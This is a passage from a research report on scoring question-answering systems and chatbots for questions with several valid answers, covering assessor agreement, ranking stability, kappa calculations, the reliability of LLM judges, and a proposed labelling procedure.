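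Neuhaus and Hein corrected some questions and removed others at the same time, so we can't say how either step alone would have changed the ranking. Both must have affected the 78B model's results, though. Its count of missed objects fell by 176, but only about 140 questions in each version had a wrong "yes" in the answer key. At least 36 of the mistakes no longer counted against it must therefore have been on questions removed as ambiguous.

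### Different assessors, similar rankings

A new set of marks may also differ from the old one because different people did the marking. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) reports on this effect in the first large competition for systems that answer questions on any subject. The assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered a question, but comparisons between systems were stable. The average tau between a ranking based on one set of opinions and the official ranking was 0.956.

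That figure comes from *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003), which repeats the analysis for the 2002 competition. Three assessors judged each of nearly 16,000 responses to 500 questions. They disagreed about only 11.8% of the responses, but most responses were obviously wrong. When at least one assessor did not mark a response "wrong", they disagreed half the time. For example, some accepted "Kidman" as the name of Tom Cruise's wife, while others insisted on "Nicole Kidman".

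When Voorhees ranked the systems by the number of correct answers according to one assessor per question, the average tau with the official ranking was still 0.945. It was 0.930 for the competition's main score, which also rewarded systems for identifying which of their answers were most reliable. On that score, which runs from 0 to 1, the single-assessor rankings reversed the order of 177 pairs of systems in total. Only four of these pairs had scores that differed by at least 0.05, and none had scores that differed by 0.07 or more.

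The rankings were probably stable because an assessor who dislikes short names dislikes them in every system's answers. This consistency helps less if systems have different habits. If one chatbot always recommends cheap laptops and another always recommends fast ones, an assessor who cares mostly about price will favour the first every time. The competition's questions each had a definite answer, so its results can't show how much this would matter for questions that ask for advice.

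Voorhees treats a tau above 0.9 as good enough in practice but warns that no value guarantees a sound evaluation, because tau depends on which systems are compared. Adding a few very poor systems that always rank last would raise tau, even if the order of the top systems were arbitrary.

### When the order holds

A lower-scoring system overtakes a higher-scoring one if its score rises by more than the other's rise plus the gap between them. Whether rankings change therefore depends on how uneven the rises are compared with the gaps between systems. The table shows both for the studies that publish the figures. Scores and changes are in percentage points, and counts of reversed pairs exclude ties.

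| Study | Original scores | Changes | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVOUNA, trivia | 71.0 to 82.1 | +7.4 to +8.1 | 0 of 10 |
| EVOUNA, searches | 50.7 to 65.4 | +9.7 to +17.0 | 1 of 10 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, without InstructGPT | 45.9 to 53.2 | +12.9 to +22.3 | 7 of 45 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, all systems | 12.6 to 53.2 | +12.9 to +58.8 | 24 of 66 |
| Neuhaus and Hein | 85.7 to 90.1 | −0.6 to +5.5 | 66 of 136 |

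The trivia scores all rose by nearly the same amount, so the order stayed the same. The changes in the last row are the smallest in the table, but they changed the ranking the most because the 17 models' scores were so close together. A large average rise in scores therefore does not reliably mean a large change in ranking.

When marking answers again raises some scores more than others, there is usually a cause that one can look for in advance. For example, InstructGPT wrote sentences where the answer key had single words, and some image models said "yes" more readily than others. Feng and colleagues show how such a one-sided error can also mislead a developer choosing between ways of stating a model's confidence. They measured each method by its Brier score, where lower is better. This is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, which is 1 for a correct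 answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If one method gives a correct answer a confidence of 1.00 and another gives it 0.72, their squared errors are 0 and 0.28², or about 0.08. If exact match wrongly rejects the answer, the errors become 1 and 0.72², or about 0.52, so the second method looks better. On 141 answers, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every marking mistake favoured the less confident method. The methods chosen using exact match looked 0.239 better than the models' own stated confidence, but by human marks they were 0.103 worse. In a repeat with new questions, they were only 0.017 worse, which could have been due to chance.

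On the new questions, judges that saw only the reference answers did not restore the correct ranking of the methods, but judges that also saw relevant facts did, except for one nearly tied pair.

Changes to the marking can reorder current systems too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports on new grading code for τ²-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. On the benchmark's banking tasks, re-grading reversed only 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions, but it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. On some older airline results, it changed 77 of 800 verdicts, in both directions, and reversed the order of two models. These changes came from the grader, not from accepting more valid answers.

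None of these studies runs the most direct test, which would be to mark the same answers to chatbot users' open questions both strictly and leniently, so there is only indirect evidence for such questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found that model rankings vary substantially between categories of prompt, with sharp differences in data processing and mathematics and unstable results on politically contested prompts. The study compares different questions rather than different ways of marking the same answers, but it makes a reversal like that of systems A and B plausible, because a model's rank on one kind of question is evidently an unreliable guide to its rank on another.

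## Whether annotators and judges can apply the label reliably

Lenient scoring only works if a marker can tell a valid alternative from a mistake, and the other approaches need a similar skill. Someone has to decide which questions to exclude, whether disagreement among raters reflects more than carelessness, and whether a laptop recommendation that sounds good is actually good. The EfficientQA raters agreed much more when judging answers than when judging questions (kappas of 0.714 and 0.226). Later studies show more clearly where people and judges make mistakes.

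### Asking annotators to review their own reasons

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion by having annotators explain their labels and later review the explanations. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and decided whether the first statement made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could choose several labels but had to explain each in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, all four saw every explanation without names, including their own, and judged whether it made sense for its label.

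Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, or about 15%. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per pair of statements, so much of the disagreement was real, at least in the sense that people stood by it.

Counting a label as an error when its annotator withdraws it sometimes gives odd results. In one pair, the first statement is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the second false given the first, explaining that the first mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator later withdrew the label, so it counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. Letting annotators review their own labels corrects slips, but it also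 removes defensible labels when annotators lose confidence and keeps bad ones when they are stubborn.

Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that the annotators who gave them stood by, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of the second rise is automatic, because removing the labels that most of the other annotators rejected leaves the ones they agree on.

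The same procedure would work for the example of the student with $600. An annotator who accepted the $1,500 laptop because they had overlooked the budget would probably change their answer on review, but one who accepted the $300 laptop because it leaves money for other things probably would not. The evaluator could record that second case as a real difference of opinion. But the procedure is slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or about 20 minutes per pair of statements, so most evaluators could use it only on a sample.

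A model might find the errors more cheaply. The researchers asked GPT-4 how much sense each explanation made, and 46 of the 100 labels it rated lowest were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. When labels were instead ranked by how many explanations the other three annotators had accepted, 47 of the 100 most suspect were errors. Over the whole list, however, the annotators' ranking was clearly better, with an average precision of 46.5 against 31.3 for GPT-4. (This measure is 100 if every error is ranked as more suspect than every valid label.) GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might close the gap. A ranking based on labels that 100 crowdworkers had given in an earlier study had only 35 errors among its 100 most suspect. Judging explanations may therefore identify errors better than collecting votes, although the comparison favours the three annotators, who had read the same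 explanations as the author of each label.

### Wrong options that are nearly right

Mistakes are especially hard to tell from valid alternatives when they are written to be tempting. *Healthy LLMs?*, the test on UK public health guidance, has 8,090 multiple-choice questions. The researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to write each question with one correct answer and six wrong options that would challenge even an expert. A wrong option gets closer to being right as it becomes more plausible, and the researchers say the point at which it becomes an equally valid answer is subjective.

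Experts reviewed 800 random questions to estimate how many were faulty. In the first round, pairs of experts reviewed 150 questions, then all the reviewers discussed each disagreement and settled on a final label. In the second, first-round reviewers checked the other 650, with one person per question. They judged 5.5% of the questions ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval: 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of these, a supposedly wrong option was as good as the stored answer.

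The interval accounts for chance in which questions the researchers sampled, but not for the possibility that other experts would set a different threshold. The discussion in the first round should have made the reviewers more consistent, but it could also have made them all too strict or too lenient. Under the written protocol, a question is acceptable if the stored answer is the best option, and invalid if another option is clearly more accurate. A tie, which was the most common fault, doesn't quite fit either description.

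The models' results partly support the reviewers' judgments. GPT-4.5 chose the stored answer to 94.2% of the questions they considered valid but only 71.4% of those they considered invalid. On average, the models chose it for about 60% of the invalid questions. That is closer to the 50% expected from choosing between two good options than to the 14% expected from guessing blindly among seven. A perfectly informed model that guessed between two answers on every invalid question would score about 97% (94.5 + 5.5/2), which is the researchers' estimate of the highest possible score.

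### How a third label can lower kappa

Evaluators sometimes respond to such difficulties by adding a label between "correct" and "wrong". This can make annotators look less reliable even if their judgments haven't changed. Suppose two annotators mark 100 answers and have a separate label for valid alternatives to the answer key. In the table, the rows are the first annotator's labels and the columns are the second's.

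| | Matches the key | Valid alternative | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the key | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Valid alternative | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 5 | 40 |

The two annotators agree on 78 of the 100 answers (28 + 10 + 40). Each uses the three labels for 34, 21 and 45 answers, so chance agreement is 0.34² + 0.21² + 0.45², or about 0.36, and kappa is 0.66.

Merging the first two labels would leave only "correct" and "wrong". The annotators would then agree on 50 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Chance agreement would be 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.51, and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is lower with three labels only because of 12 answers that both annotators accept but only one considers a match for the key. These disagreements don't affect a lenient score.

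A third label doesn't always lower kappa. If the annotators had agreed about those 12 answers, kappa would have risen to 0.84. Evaluators should therefore report kappa both for the full set of labels and for the decision that affects the score. Reporting agreement for each label also helps. When one of these annotators marks an answer wrong, the other agrees 89% of the time (40 out of 45). For "valid alternative", the other agrees only 48% of the time (10 out of 21), so a single annotator's use of that label is weak evidence that it applies.

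*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how chatbots react when users disagree with them. Its judge chose among four labels for what happened to the chatbot's original claim, and it matched only 44.9% of the labels on which two people agreed. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, it matched 85.2%. Merging labels can never lower the raw percentage, so some rise is unsurprising, but a gain of 40 points suggests that the judge could usually tell the main outcomes apart and struggled with the finer distinctions. The 44.9% is puzzling because the judge would be expected to do better on cases where two people agree, yet its kappa with one annotator on a larger sample was 0.52, which requires at least 52% agreement.

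### Eight classes of answer in order

Yotkova and colleagues use eight classes instead of three. These classes, discussed earlier, are ordered from most to least correct. The table illustrates them with invented answers to "Name three cities in Europe", where the reference answer is "Paris, Rome, Madrid".

| Rank | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid |
| 1 | Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
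| 1 | Alternative-correct | Oslo, Prague, Lisbon |
| 2 | Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals |
| 3 | Partial | Paris and Rome |
| 4 | Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| 5 | Invalid | Cairo, Lima, Tokyo |
| 6 | Contradictory | There are no cities in Europe |

The paper uses the order of the classes to test automatic scoring methods. Each of the three top classes should have a higher average score than each of the five below, which gives 15 comparisons, and the five lower classes give another ten among themselves. A method fails a comparison if the less correct class has an equal or higher average. On 7,827 answers, the paper's own method, which uses entailment between statements, failed four of the 25 comparisons. COMET, a trained measure of similarity, failed nine, and BLEU, which counts shared strings of words, failed 14.

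This test is useful because it shows what kind of answer a method misjudges. On real answers from three older models, the method failed 12 comparisons in total. We calculate from the published averages that in ten of the 12, valid alternatives scored below a less correct class. The method's main weakness is therefore in separating valid alternatives from less correct answers, a distinction that lenient scoring needs.

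A method could still be a poor marker after passing all 25 comparisons. The test doesn't compare the three top classes with each other, so a method that gave exact answers 0.98 and valid alternatives 0.50 would pass as long as everything else scored lower. It also compares averages, which can be in the right order even when many individual answers are not. Given one valid alternative and one wrong answer, the paper's method scored the valid one higher 73% of the time, compared with 61% for COMET and 37% for BLEU.

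It is less clear how reliably people can apply the eight classes. Two people each relabelled a different share of 1,638 of the answers, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed with each other. The kappa between their labels and the original ones was 0.779. But each original label was the class a language model had been told to illustrate when it wrote the answer, and answers written as examples are easier to classify than a chatbot's ordinary answers.

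### Judging answers of similar quality

The largest set of human ratings for open questions discussed here is in Infinity-Chat, a collection from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o picked out 26,070 queries that allow several good answers from real conversations with chatbots. Three people checked each of 100 queries, and for 89 of them a majority agreed that the query was open.

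People agreed less about how open the queries were. For one query, one person thought there were fewer than three reasonable answers and two thought there were more than 20. This suggests that a yes-or-no label is more realistic than a count of valid answers. But the check covered only queries that GPT-4o had called open, so it could not measure how many open queries GPT-4o had missed.

The researchers then collected 31,250 ratings. For each of 50 queries, 25 people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of responses. GPT-4o's ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.434 with the average human ratings. This correlation fell as the researchers narrowed the set to responses with increasingly similar human ratings, reaching 0.277 in the narrowest set. For the best reward model, a model trained to predict which responses people like, the correlation fell from 0.462 to 0.351.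 Correlations also fell for responses that raters disagreed about.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models need a better grasp of fine distinctions between good responses. That may be true, but the fall in correlation is weak evidence for it, because correlations shrink whenever the things being compared become more alike. Suppose a judge's random errors are the same size everywhere, and human ratings in the selected group vary only k times as much as in the full set. A correlation of r then becomes

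k·r / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

If the selection reduced the spread of the human ratings by 40% (k = 0.6), a correlation of r = 0.434 would fall to 0.28 with no change in GPT-4o's accuracy. The same effect may contribute to the lower correlation on divisive responses, since a response that half the raters love and half dislike gets an average near the middle.

Whether errors of this size matter depends on how someone uses the ratings. A judge that makes them would be unreliable at picking the better of two good laptops, but it might still be good enough for the easier task of accepting both and rejecting a laptop that doesn't exist.

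### Judges in 2026

The judges in Infinity-Chat are now old, but some tests from 2026 cover newer ones. The most relevant paper, *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), collected 6,191 riddles from native speakers of 51 languages. The answer to one German riddle, about the name of "the German 9/11", is "Schicksalstag" (day of fate), a name for 9 November. The riddle writers aimed for a single exact answer, but systems sometimes found another that native speakers accepted. Native speakers labelled 68,067 different answers, so judges can be tested specifically on valid alternatives.

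Individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of the valid alternatives, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. In the earlier example of a 1,000-question test, 60 answers to labelled questions matched the key and another 120 were valid alternatives. A judge that rejected 5% of the matching answers and 27% of the alternatives would reject about 35 valid answers in total, lowering the lenient score from 82% to about 78.5%. That is still much closer to the truth than the 70% from strict scoring, but the systems that give unusual answers would lose the most.

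A second judge would be of limited help, because the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. They were also too lenient with the strongest models, which could exaggerate those models' lead. Nguyen and colleagues used judges mainly for answers that native speakers had not labelled, and left unresolved cases out of the accuracy figures.

Some judges are stricter than people, and others are more lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of answers to legal questions, people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers, often because they lacked detail, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge usually erred by giving credit where people did not. Two people who applied the same grading criteria had a kappa of 0.82, while the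 judge's kappas with them were 0.69 and 0.64. An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's errors on the questions at hand and can't reuse a correction from another test.

The result of that check also depends on which answers are used. *Healthy LLMs?* also asked its questions without options and used GPT-4o mini to judge the replies. To test the judge, the researchers put known right and wrong options into chatbot-style sentences, and it classified over 99% of them correctly. But when four judge models marked real replies, the kappa among them was only 0.64, so they can't all have been 99% accurate on those replies, which were presumably much less clear-cut than the test sentences. Judges do better when they have a list of valid answers, as in *Why Don't You Know?*, but the laptop question has no such list.

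### A procedure for checking the label

These results suggest a way to apply the label that an evaluator could afford. None of the studies above tested it as a whole.

1. Label the questions before anyone sees a system's answers.
2. Require a second valid answer, with a source or a reason, for every question that gets the label.
3. Have a second annotator label a sample of the questions independently.
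4. Have two people mark a sample of the answers, and report their agreement separately for open questions.
5. Test the judge on valid alternatives as well as on answers that match the key.

Relabelling only the questions a system got wrong inflates its score, and the first step guards against this. An evaluator who adds the label later should say so and mark every system again.

The second step replaces an impression with something another person can check. For the student with $600, the annotator would have to name model B, give its price and say why it suits a student. For the question about Georgia, the second answer would be Atlanta, which shows that the question is ambiguous rather than open. *Why Don't You Know?* had this kind of proof from the start, because it took questions that already had a list of valid answers and rewrote them to ask for just one.

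Finding a second answer can show that the label is right, but annotators may fail to find one that exists, so the sample for the third step should include questions without the label. The sample also has to be fairly large. With 150 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.52 in this report's first example would run from roughly 0.37 to 0.67. If only a fifth of the questions have the label, a random sample of 150 would contain about 30 labelled questions. It would be better to sample labelled and unlabelled questions separately and weight the results by their true shares when calculating an overall figure.

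When two annotators disagree, they can write down their reasons and review them later, as in *VARIERR NLI*. The evaluator can correct the label if one annotator withdraws their judgment, but should keep both judgments if neither does. Annotators marking answers also need a way to say that both verdicts are reasonable, since forced choices can hide this, as Guerdan and colleagues argue.

Reports need a separate agreement figure for open questions because high agreement on single-answer questions can hide poor agreement on open ones. If two people agree on 97% of answers to single-answer questions and 75% of answers to open ones, and a fifth of the questions are open, their overall agreement is 92.6%. A reader who saw only that figure could not tell that they disagreed on one in four answers to the open questions.

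The judge's error rates on open questions should also come from real answers that people have marked, including plenty of valid ones that don't match the key. If people accepted 100 such answers and the judge rejected 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its rejection rate would run from about 18% to 36%. That is precise enough to show that the judge is too strict, but not to correct a score exactly.
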